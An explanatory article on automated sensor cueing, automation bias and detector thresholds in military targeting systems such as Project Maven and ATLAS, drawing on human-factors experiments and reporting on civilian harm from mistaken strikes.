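# Automated sensor cueing and automation bias in targeting decisions

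## How machines direct sensors and people to possible targets

Sensor cueing means using the output of one sensor or algorithm to decide where another sensor, or a person, looks next. A cue is any machine signal that a place or object deserves a look, such as a box on an image or a command that turns a camera. Armed forces use cueing because their satellites, drones and vehicle cameras collect far more imagery than their staff can watch. One sensor covers a wide area in low detail, software searches the result, and a cue sends a sharper camera or a human analyst to a particular spot.

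In aided target recognition, software detects and labels possible targets in the sensor data, and a human judges whether the labels are right. A decision-support system recommends or ranks possible targets for attack, and a human accepts or rejects them. Both rely on the human to catch the machine's errors before they lead to attacks on civilians or friendly troops. People may catch fewer errors than expected, partly because they trust the machine too much and partly because its cue has already determined what they look at.

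### One object through the chain

In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps at a command post in North Carolina reviewed satellite images that a program had just scanned. The program suggested a possible target, a decommissioned tank, for them to confirm. After they confirmed it, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

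A longer chain has a second sensor in the middle, and information is lost at every link. One hypothetical case is a pickup truck parked behind a barn.

The wide-area sensor records the truck as a small patch in a large image. In infrared, the patch's shade of grey represents heat, so the image doesn't show paint or lettering. A single satellite photograph doesn't show where the truck has been, so nobody can tell from it whether the truck is carrying milk or mortar shells.

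A detection algorithm then scores how closely the patch resembles the military vehicles in its training examples. Somebody has set a decision criterion, the score at which the software issues a cue. If the truck scores just below it, no cue goes out, and nobody later in the process learns how close it came. The second-best label (perhaps "farm vehicle") is often lost at this point too.

A cue must include the object's position. In early trials of the Pentagon's Project Maven, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, a Navy and Marine Corps tool called Minotaur calculated a detected object's coordinates and showed its location on a map. A camera with a narrower field of view can then turn to that point. The operator sees more detail, maybe enough to make out a load under a tarpaulin, but can no longer see the surroundings, which here include a farmhouse, or whatever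 the camera was pointing at before.

The software marks a possible target, such as a truck, by drawing a box around it on the analyst's screen. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a US Army and university study, describes opaque, coloured boxes as the usual design. Unless the designers have added some sign of uncertainty, the box looks the same whether the target's score was very high or just high enough for the box to appear.

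The analyst looks and confirms the software's identification. The analyst can record any doubt about the tarpaulin only if the software has a place for it and there is time to type. The commander then sees a location, a type of vehicle and the fact that the software and an analyst agree. The commander may take this as two independent opinions, although the analyst formed theirs with the software's already on the screen.

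### ATLAS: a cueing system inside a vehicle

The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System, or ATLAS, is a US Army prototype that brings most of this chain together at one gunner's station. A mounted infrared sensor scans the scene, and machine-learning software picks out possible threats. According to C4ISRNET's *Mixed-reality systems can bring soldier feedback into development earlier than ever before* (2020), the gunner then touches the image of a target on a screen, the gun turns towards it, and the system recommends ammunition and a type of response. The whole sequence takes seconds, though the gunner still has to pull the trigger.

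A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) sat at the prototype and described its display. Black-and-white infrared video of the range filled the screen, and still close-ups of the objects the software had picked ran down the left edge. The objects were dummies standing in for infantry and vehicles, and one real pickup truck. Each close-up shows an object at the moment of detection, without its surroundings, and a gunner who works down the column is following a list the software made.

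Soldiers who tried a virtual version of the system found a different problem. When a gunner selected a picture, the system moved the sensor feed to the object in it. Afterwards, soldiers "could easily lose track of where they were scanning previously", according to the Army's own account, *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities* (Snyder, 2021). A gunner who loses track may search one stretch of ground twice and another not at all. The engineers added a function that returns the view to its earlier position once the gunner has reviewed the object. Soldiers worked with it extensively in the 2021 tests, though Snyder gives no figures for how well it helped. Even with this function, the gunner misses anything that crosses the earlier view while the sensor is pointed elsewhere.

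The virtual tests used a simulated targeting algorithm instead of the real one, and the testers controlled how well it performed. This matters for safety because they could deliberately give soldiers less accurate data and observe the effects. More than 40 soldiers had taken part by late 2020, according to C4ISRNET, but its report contains no results on how they coped with the poorer data.

The Army also hoped that such software would let one person do the work of two. In an M1 Abrams tank, the commander scans in all directions and hands a target to the gunner, who engages it. Breaking Defense's reporter doubted that merging the jobs was wise, since a crew with feeds from drones, robots and satellites may need somebody dedicated to interpreting them. The doubt seems well founded for cueing in particular, because with two people, one can follow the cue while the other keeps looking elsewhere.

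Soldiers tried ATLAS again in autumn 2022, in five weeks of force-on-force experiments that DVIDS's *Project Convergence 2022* (2023) records.

### The Maven Smart System: cueing for a whole headquarters

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to search drone video by computer. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. The current platform, the Maven Smart System, covers much more of the targeting process than ATLAS does. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes software that highlights images for intelligence analysts, then passes their work to the decision-makers who choose targets, to the firing units, and back to analysts who assess the damage.

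The Maven Smart System combines data from more than 150 sources, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, lists object detections from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds radar signals and electronic communications. *Project Maven* also describes the system's display, where yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. The blue boxes serve as a safeguard, but they protect only the places that someone has entered and kept up to date.

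Maven recommends how to strike targets as well as where to look. Klare reports that in the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, Maven identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. A commander could go from target to strike plan by clicking on one screen.

Accounts differ on the role of language models. Klare writes that after Anthropic's Claude was added to the system in late 2024, commanders could use the combination to produce target lists by category and rank them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helps to synchronise other modules and does not recommend targets. (Klare adds that the military has since barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI.) The disagreement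 about Claude's role matters to anyone who later has to trace a wrong entry, because the fault could lie in an old database record, an image detector or the software that assembled the list, and each needs a different repair.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports 20,000 active users in 2025 and licences at every US combatant command by early 2026. A senior Pentagon official gave figures of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers, and by late November the Coast Guard was also pursuing the system (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Many of these users will work on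 supply or planning and never see a target.

People discussing Maven often cite the 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days with its help. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. But staff may have prepared many of these targets long before they were struck, so the strike rate does not show how long anyone spent checking each one.

Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly twenty people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that the United States ran in the 2003 Iraq war with more than two thousand staff. The smaller cell did so in a series of exercises, not in combat. Army leaders said they wanted to make a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If twenty people shared that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

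### Recommending, selecting, planning and finding

Unlike autonomous weapons, ATLAS and Maven do not attack on their own. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, define an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person activates it, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish the two kinds of system by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus can fire on it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it.

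The distinction depends entirely on that person, so it is only as solid as their judgment. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can blur in practice, with the human reduced to a passive approver. Defense One reports that US policy requires humans to select all targets, but such a rule does not establish how much they know when they do so.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also work at different points in an operation. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing target lists and choosing means, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used in the third phase, while decision-support systems can influence several, so a machine may introduce an error long before the day of the strike.

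Defense One outlines how people plan targets in advance. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and no-strike lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for the units that fly. Planning a day's air sorties this way traditionally takes 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, which leaves time to check targets, at least in principle. The typical danger is outdated information, because a building can change its use after it enters the database, as a school at Minab in Iran had done before a US strike hit it.

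Unlike targets listed in advance, a target found during an operation, such as a truck behind a barn, may have been unknown that morning. The imagery is fresh but limited, the object may move, and nobody has had weeks to find out who else uses the barn. ATLAS deals only with targets of this kind. Maven handles both kinds, so a reviewer may see similar boxes on its map for a years-old record and a minutes-old detection.

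### Automation bias and its relatives

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy and the other available evidence justify. The concept goes back to 1996, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described how people use an automated aid as a shortcut instead of searching for and weighing information themselves. An analyst who accepts the output of a very reliable detector, and has no evidence against it, is not showing automation bias even if the output turns out to be wrong.

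Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe two kinds of automation bias error in *What is Human in Judgment?*. A commission error is acting on a wrong output despite available evidence against it. For example, an analyst confirms a box labelled "rocket launcher" even though the next frame shows villagers filling buckets from a water tanker. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst reports an area clear because the machine drew no box around a friendly patrol visible at the edge of the image.

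Complacency means checking a machine less than its known error rate warrants. An analyst who knows that one label in ten is wrong but opens the full image for only one in a hundred is complacent, even in a week when the machine happens to be right every time and the analyst makes no errors. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of good checking.

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that both depend on where attention goes. A person with several tasks shifts attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling. The result is complacency in monitoring and errors of commission or omission in decisions. They found both effects in experts as well as novices. On this account, the analyst who confirms the water tanker may have had two radio channels and a chat window open, and need not be lazy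 or especially trusting.

By contrast, algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, after a detector twice flags a haystack, an analyst might ignore the detector for the rest of the shift and rely on unaided search, which has performed worse in the past. Aversion can also kill civilians if the rejected advice was that an object is not a target. Kahn and colleagues point out that automation bias and algorithm aversion are not simply opposite ends of one scale. Strong automation bias rules out aversion, but a person without the bias is not necessarily averse.

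A safe system needs calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the machine's actual accuracy in current conditions. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed. They went to the developers instead of abandoning it, and the developers worked with them to improve it across different conditions. To do this, the soldiers had to see that performance had dropped, which is very hard for one kind of error.

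### Places that no cue points to

Somebody usually looks at the object after a machine raises a false alarm, which leaves evidence of the error, but a missed object may leave none because nobody would have looked without a cue.

Suppose software scans 1,000 places and raises 50 cues, and analysts examine all 50 and find 40 correct. The log then shows that one in five cues was false, but it contains nothing about the other 950 places, where the software may have missed no objects or a hundred. A commander who reads that 80 per cent of cues were correct can easily conclude, without any evidence from the log, that the software finds 80 per cent of the objects present.

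In ordinary image reading the problem is milder, because the whole picture stays on file and a second reader can go back to it. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* cites research on radiologists in which conspicuous computer marks drew attention away from other important information or led readers to stop searching too early, especially when what they were looking for was rare. With sensor cueing, information can also be lost before anyone looks at an image, because the narrow camera never turns to the uncued place and so takes no detailed picture of it. Archived wide-area data helps somewhat, but an investigator who finds a grey patch in it may not have enough detail to tell what the patch was.

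These misses can include a family in the next field or a friendly patrol, as well as enemy vehicles. A system trained to find launchers and tanks won't necessarily flag civilians or friendly troops, and their absence from the display can make an attack look safer than it is.

In a laboratory, Snyder explains, the Army's perception researchers can count what soldiers miss because they show many soldiers the same stored photographs and know exactly what each soldier is seeing. Nobody has that information in the field. Getting some of it requires sending a sensor or an analyst to a sample of the places that the software passed over, which uses up time that cueing was supposed to save.

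## Judging how often a cue is right and setting the detector's threshold

The share of cues that are right depends partly on where the software is used. Three numbers determine that share. The base rate is the share of examined objects that are real targets. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. Where real targets are rare, most of a detector's cues can be wrong even if it has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate.

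### How much a cue should change a reviewer's mind

Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 50 are targets. Its hit rate is 90 per cent, so it flags 45 of the 50. Its false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, so it also flags 199 of the 9,950 trucks, sheds and water tankers that are not targets. Of the 244 cues, 45 (18 per cent) are right.

That figure surprises people who read "90 per cent" as the chance that a cue is right. Still, the cue raises the chance that a given object is a target from 1 in 200 to nearly 1 in 5. The calculation is easiest in odds, which start at 1 to 199. A target is 45 times as likely as a non-target to set off a cue (90 per cent divided by 2 per cent), so the odds become 45 to 199. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how much the cue should change a reviewer's estimate of the odds.

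A flagged object is more likely to be a target than an unflagged one, but a reviewer who assumes it is probably a target before looking at anything else gives the cue too much weight. To raise the probability that the object is a target from 18 per cent to 95 per cent, the reviewer needs further evidence that is about 84 times as likely to appear if the object is a target as if it is not. Looking again at the same grey patch is unlikely to provide that evidence.

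Two reviewers can produce very different lists from the same 244 cues. The rates here are invented for illustration. A careful reviewer passes 90 per cent of the true cues and 5 per cent of the false ones, which leaves about 40 targets and 10 non-targets, so 80 per cent of the list is right. A reviewer who relies heavily on the machine passes 98 per cent of the true cues and 30 per cent of the false ones, which leaves about 44 targets and 60 non-targets, so 42 per cent of the list is right.

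By relying on the machine, the second reviewer passes fewer than four more real targets and 50 more things that are not targets, or about 14 mistakes for each gain. That exchange is hard to defend if the list feeds attacks. But a high pass rate alone does not prove automation bias, since most of the cues may be right. The share of false cues that a reviewer passes is better evidence, but measuring it requires knowing which cues were false.

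### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory separates two things that hits and false alarms mix together. Sensitivity is how well a detector or a person can tell targets from non-targets. The decision criterion is how much evidence either one requires before saying "target". See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, a US Air Force study of radar images, apply the theory to cueing. In their most common form the two formulas are:

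sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 2 per cent becomes −2.05. The detector in the example has a sensitivity of about 3.3 and a criterion of about 0.4. The criterion is positive for a cautious detector and negative for a lenient one.

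In a simple model, the scores of non-targets form one bell curve, and the scores of real targets form another, further to the right by d′. The threshold is a vertical line, and the software flags everything to the right of it. Moving the line to the right reduces both false alarms and hits. To reduce false alarms without losing hits, engineers must move the curves further apart with a better sensor or algorithm.

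By the same arithmetic, the careful reviewer's sensitivity is about 2.9, and that of the reviewer who relied on the machine is about 2.6. If the careful reviewer had only become more lenient, until 98 per cent of true cues passed, about 19 per cent of false cues would have passed too. The reviewer who relied on the machine let through 30 per cent of false cues. The difference comes from being worse at telling true cues from false ones, as one would expect of somebody who has stopped looking closely. Telling that reviewer to be stricter would therefore fix only part of the problem.

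The best criterion follows from the base rate and the costs of the two errors. Flagging a non-target has a cost, C(false), and so does failing to flag a target, C(miss). The expected cost is lowest if the software flags an object only when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is above

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [C(false) / C(miss)]

where p is the base rate. The required evidence rises as targets become rarer, and it rises as false alarms become more harmful.

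In the example, the first bracket is 199. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an object that only just clears the detector's threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, whereas the earlier figure of 45 is the average over all flagged objects. The detector therefore draws a box around a borderline object that has a less than 2 per cent chance of being a target.

This threshold is best only if a miss is 55 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio might be reasonable if a false cue wastes ten seconds of an analyst's time. If the two errors were equally bad, the best threshold would be far stricter, and the software would flag about 27 real targets and 6 non-targets.

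The harm from a false cue also depends on who checks it. The careful reviewer passes one false cue in twenty and the leaning reviewer passes six, so a false cue is six times as likely to reach the leaning reviewer's list. If wrong attacks account for most of the harm, the likelihood ratio required to send that reviewer a cue should be six times as high. A threshold set for careful reviewers is therefore too low for those who check less carefully.

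No formula can determine how to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss, which here may mean weighing a family's lives against a missed launcher. Engineers choose a weighting when they set the threshold, even if they never write it down. Acceptable average results do not justify any particular attack, because the threshold determines when the software flags an object for a closer look, and the decision to attack needs evidence about the object itself.

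### The same threshold where targets are rarer

A detector tuned in one district may produce nearly worthless cues in another, even without a malfunction. In the table, only the number of real targets varies, while the detector's rates and both reviewers' illustrative rates are held fixed.

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Cues that are right | List right after the careful reviewer | List right after the leaning reviewer |
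|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70% | 98% | 89% |
| 50 | 18% | 80% | 42% |
| 5 | 2% | 29% | 7% |

Even the leaning reviewer looks competent in the top row, and a commander could fairly conclude from that district's results that the process works. The careful reviewer does the same job in the bottom row, but most entries on the resulting list are wrong.

Resetting the threshold helps. If a miss still counts as 55 times as bad as a false cue, the best setting for the bottom row cuts the false cues from about 200 to about 30, but the software then finds an average of 3.6 of the five real targets instead of 4.5. The reviewers need to know that even with this setting, only about one cue in nine is right.

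They also need to estimate the base rate, and the number of cues is a poor guide to it. In the example, 244 cues fit 50 real targets if the false-alarm rate is exactly 2 per cent. At 2.2 per cent, the same number of cues would fit about 27 real targets, and at 2.5 per cent the expected false alarms alone outnumber the cues. Because a small error in the false-alarm rate measured on a test range can distort the estimate this much, somebody has to examine a sample of objects closely, and do it again when the situation changes.

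Laboratory studies tend to use high base rates because participants would otherwise see almost no targets. In one experiment that See and colleagues review, about half the objects were targets, and people did better with an aid that had a 90 per cent hit rate and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate than without it. About nine in ten of the aid's cues were right. With 50 targets among 10,000 objects, only about 4 per cent would be. The experiment is therefore good evidence about aided search when most cues are right, but weak evidence about search when most are wrong and a reviewer may have just rejected twenty in a row.

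New terrain can lower sensitivity as well. In See and colleagues' own experiment, background foliage made observers slower, less accurate and less confident.

### Acting on alarms and relaxing in their absence

People respond to a detector in two ways, and each kind of machine error might be expected to affect a different one. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* (Chen, 2009) defines compliance as acting on the alerts and reliance as taking no precautions when there is no alert. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

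Some reliance on the detector is sensible. In the worked example, only 5 of the 9,756 unflagged objects are targets, about 1 in 1,950. But the absence of a flag does not show that an area is free of civilians, or of anything else the software isn't looking for.

In 2001, Joachim Meyer proposed a model in which frequent false alarms reduce compliance and frequent misses reduce reliance. If so, operators who get many false alarms should do worse at the task the machine is helping with, while operators whose machine often misses things should do worse at other work because they keep going back to check the raw picture. Early experiments with simulated drone controls fitted this model. But in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed the operator's other work at least as much as misses did. They suggested that false alarms had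 lowered trust in the whole system.

When US special operators in Somalia first used Project Maven's algorithms, the detections flickered on and off because the software assessed each video frame separately, the journalist Katrina Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). The software was also "picking up everything", and the analysts soon stopped using it. They tried again after someone who understood their work joined them and helped adjust it. During a live raid, an algorithm then detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at that stage, which suggests that a detector can be worth consulting even when it is wrong most of the time.

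#### The gunner experiment

*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008), a US Army study, tested both kinds of error on 24 students. They acted as gunners in a simulated vehicle while running a ground robot and answering a spoken question every 33 seconds. Each 15-minute route contained ten hostile figures to engage and ten civilians to report aloud. A red dot on a diagram and a vibrating belt cued the direction of the hostile figures only.

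Half the students used a cueing system prone to false alarms, which flagged all ten hostile figures but also gave eight false cues. The other half used a system prone to misses, which flagged only two of the ten hostile figures but gave no false cues. Chen and Terrence describe both systems as 60 per cent reliable, since each was correct on 12 occasions out of 20. But only 56 per cent of the first system's cues were right, compared with 100 per cent of the second's.

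| Average share noticed | Robot task | False-alarm-prone cues | Miss-prone cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile figures | Watching its video | 78% | 61% |
| Hostile figures | Supervising it | 55% | 53% |
| Hostile figures | Steering it | 64% | 50% |
| Civilians | Watching its video | 33% | 58% |
| Civilians | Supervising it | 44% | 47% |
| Civilians | Steering it | 32% | 41% |

The results also differed between students, which the averages do not show. Students who rated themselves good at focusing and switching attention found more hostile figures with the miss-prone cues, while those who rated themselves poor at it found more with the false-alarm-prone cues. Chen and Terrence infer that the first group largely discounted the cues when many were false alarms, although following every cue should have let them find over 80 per cent of the hostile figures. The second group followed the cues,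 so they did well when the system missed nothing and badly when it missed most targets. Both groups rated their trust in the system similarly, so a supervisor could not have used a trust questionnaire to tell them apart.

The results on noticing civilians matter most for preventing mistaken attacks, but they are also the least certain. Only twelve students used each system. Chen and Terrence report that those with good attentional control noticed significantly more civilians when the cues were miss-prone, but their test statistic (F = 3.6, with 1 and 16 degrees of freedom) is below the 4.5 that the usual 5 per cent standard requires. The pattern is plausible but needs a larger trial. Chen and Terrence also cite their earlier experiment with perfectly reliable cues, in which students noticed fewer civilians with cueing than without it. Flagging hostile figures more accurately may therefore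 not help users notice civilians, whom the machine never flags.

### False markers and missing markers

A larger experiment isolated the search task. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) analysed data from 140 students and online workers who clicked on tanks in still pictures of grassland, with no time limit. Small tank icons floated over objects to cue the search. When the cues were wrong, one group saw icons over houses and the other saw real tanks without icons. Each participant searched scenes at six levels of cue reliability, from 25 to 100 per cent, and some scenes with no icons.

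People never did worse with missing icons than they did unaided, because they searched for longer and found the tanks themselves. Even fairly few false icons did harm. Compared with the missing-icon group, people who saw false icons were more than four times as likely to miss tanks and twice as likely to click on something else. Distance made both problems worse, presumably because a small, faraway shape is harder to check against its label.

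The false-icon group's missed tanks are odd because every real tank in that group had an icon. Monfort and colleagues think that these participants gave up. As false icons multiplied, they spent less time on each scene and reported less mental fatigue. They also became more likely to accept a false icon, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. The analysts in Somalia abandoned their software because of clutter, whereas the participants in this experiment had the icons in front of them throughout. An operator who is not allowed to switch off a bad detector could gradually start accepting its false cues.

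The design probably exaggerates the contrast. In the false-icon group, houses replaced tanks, so the least reliable block contained only 9 real tanks, while the missing-icon group always had 36. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Some of the harm that Monfort and colleagues attribute to false icons may therefore come from the lower base rate of tanks, although false icons and low base rates often occur together in the field.

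Both groups gave similar ratings of trust and workload, despite performing very differently. Monfort and colleagues conclude that soldiers may not realise how a poor system is affecting them. This conclusion is indirect, since it rests on survey answers about trust, workload and remaining mental energy, and no soldiers took part. But it fits the radar experiment by See and colleagues, in which twelve volunteers looked for a missile launcher in 360 images, half of which had four cue boxes. Overall, the boxes made the volunteers more confident but not faster or more accurate. In a third of the cued images, all four boxes were false, and the volunteers did worse on these than on images with no boxes.

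Monfort and colleagues note that some sensors then in development would let soldiers change the sensitivity themselves. Adjustable thresholds need care because a soldier who fears missing something will be tempted to turn the sensitivity up, and may not notice the effect of the extra false alarms. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting the adjustment through the system, training, or both. Where software is unreliable at long range, they suggest cueing only nearer objects and telling people to search for distant ones themselves.

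### Whether 70 per cent is enough

The best-known single figure proposed for how reliable an aid must be comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who pooled the results of earlier studies in a 2005 report that became a journal article in 2007. Chen and Terrence quote their conclusion that an aid with a reliability below 0.70 was worse than none, and add that operators often ignore alerts from such a system.

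Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, objects that the figure is an average over widely varying studies. In search and identification tasks, the crossover varied with the type of error, the distance, the kind of judgment people had to make, and the outcome measured, so an aid might pass on one measure and fail on another.

The objection is convincing, partly because "reliability" has no single meaning. The detector in the worked example classifies 98 per cent of all objects correctly, yet 82 per cent of its cues are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.5 per cent correct. How useful a given accuracy is also depends on the number of possible answers. An aid that is right half the time is useless for a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced answers, but far better than chance at naming one of seven classes of ship.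 In a 1990 ship study that See and colleagues describe, people did better with an aid that was right 50 per cent of the time than with none. In a follow-up a year later, only the aids that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time gave a significant improvement.

Studies of radar images that counted false alarms per image disagree on how many are acceptable. In a 1986 study, people using an aid with three false alarms per image found the right target 67 per cent of the time, the same rate as people with no aid. With one false alarm per image, they reached 90 per cent. A 1980 study found little difference between one false alarm and four. Its participants disliked having more than four but also found too few disconcerting.

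A requirement of "70 per cent reliability" could therefore admit a harmful system or exclude a useful one. A better specification would state the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate expected in each area of use, and require that the same people make fewer errors with the aid than without it. That comparison has to include errors about civilians and friendly forces, which a score for finding vehicles leaves out.

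### What is public about Maven's accuracy

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for Project Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* relays Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that the training data was skewed towards deserts and that Maven performed worse elsewhere.

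These figures are historical, because they describe software from 2024 or earlier. They were also incomplete when published. If 60 and 84 per cent are hit rates, nobody can calculate sensitivity or the share of correct cues without the false-alarm rates. An analyst could identify 84 per cent of tanks and also mistake many tractors for tanks.

Earlier claims about Maven have the same gap. Trajectory Magazine repeats a report that the system was about 80 per cent accurate in identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017. Kraus describes detections in Somalia that were wrong more than half the time. The places and conditions differed, but both figures could be true even of a single detector if the first measured the share of real objects it found and the second measured the share of its detections that were false.

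No newer accuracy figure appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" without giving a number. *The Maven Program*, a page by the contractor Everforth ECS, quotes the agency's director as saying in 2025 that the models' latency had improved by 80 per cent in a year. Latency is delay, so that figure describes speed, not accuracy. Today's models may be much better than those of 2024, but outsiders cannot tell by how much or in what weather.

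Even a complete set of figures would measure only how well the detector finds what the test counts as a target. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the October 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A test of vehicle detection would count this as a correct detection, because there was a vehicle. The relevant base rate was the share of vehicles on that road that night that carried fighters, and training a detector to recognise vehicles does not provide that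 figure.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, finds no evidence that Maven made US targeting more accurate or less harmful, but notes that the number of strikes its algorithms aided remains classified. Without that number, nobody outside the military can settle the question either way by comparing the rate of mistaken attacks with and without the software.

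## Choosing how the cue is shown: what it does to attention

The same detection, with the same chance of being right, can direct users' attention to different things depending on how it is displayed. A bright box draws the eye to one object, while an arrow at the edge of the view gives only a direction. Most experiments on this choice use augmented reality, in which a headset or helmet lays computer graphics over the wearer's view of the world, but boxes on an ordinary screen can cause the same problems.

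### How a cue shortens a search

People who search a cluttered scene for something that doesn't stand out mostly inspect one object after another. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, describe such a search with a simple formula:

average search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of objects, T is the time it takes to inspect and dismiss one, and a is the time for everything else, mainly confirming that the object found is the right one. The formula divides by two because searchers find the target halfway through on average. With a perfect cue they inspect only one object, and the time falls to a + T.

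Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, timed 24 people wearing a headset as they looked for one of 32 toy-brick objects placed around a room. The search took 10.2 seconds on average without help and 4.9 seconds with an arrow that always pointed to the right object. If the arrow saved time by sparing people a look at about 15 other objects, each object took about a third of a second to check, and the rest of the task took about four and a half seconds. Searchers who skip those objects cannot notice anything odd about them.

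A flashing mark beside an object saves time by drawing the gaze there almost automatically, provided the object is already in view. Other cues need interpreting. In the same experiment, people with a small overhead map took 6.7 seconds, presumably because they had to work out a direction in the room from the map.

Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, explains that people spread their attention widely when they know only roughly where to look, and concentrate it when a cue gives the exact spot. Graphics on a visor may narrow attention further. McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, discuss models in which a pilot can attend to the graphics or the world behind them, but not both at once, even though they overlap.

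Finally, people tend to stop once they have found something. That is sensible if there is only one thing to find, but to be sure there is nothing else of interest they have to inspect every object, which takes a + nT, or roughly 16 seconds in the room with 32 objects. With the arrow, people finished in five seconds, and an analyst who confirms a cued launcher that quickly has not checked whether anyone is standing behind it.

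### The tank and the nuclear device

Attentional tunnelling means focusing on one place or display for so long that one misses important events elsewhere. The classic military demonstration comes from Yeh, Wickens and Seagull's *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998), a report for the US Army that preceded their better-known 1999 journal article.

Sixteen people, half of them from the Army, sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on three walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. They searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines, said whether each tank or soldier was friendly or hostile, and gave its compass bearing. An arrow pointed to every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers. They found mines much faster with the arrow than without it, but no more accurately.

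In about one search in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, which the arrow never pointed to. Yeh and colleagues told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and made it stand out more from the background than the other objects. Participants reported the device 72 per cent of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53 per cent when it was near a cued tank. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

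The device was always within 15 degrees of the tank or soldier, so the arrow led people close to the device, but they still missed it more often. This suggests that turning a camera or a head towards an area does not ensure that anyone examines what else is there. A friendly patrol beside a cued vehicle could be in the middle of the picture and go unreported.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the effect. Participants could report only one object per search, and the scene then went dark, so anyone who reported the tank first could not go back for the device. Also, because tanks always had cues and soldiers never did, some of the difference could come from the tanks themselves. On the other hand, participants knew about the device and saw it repeatedly, and people might do worse with something they haven't been told to expect.

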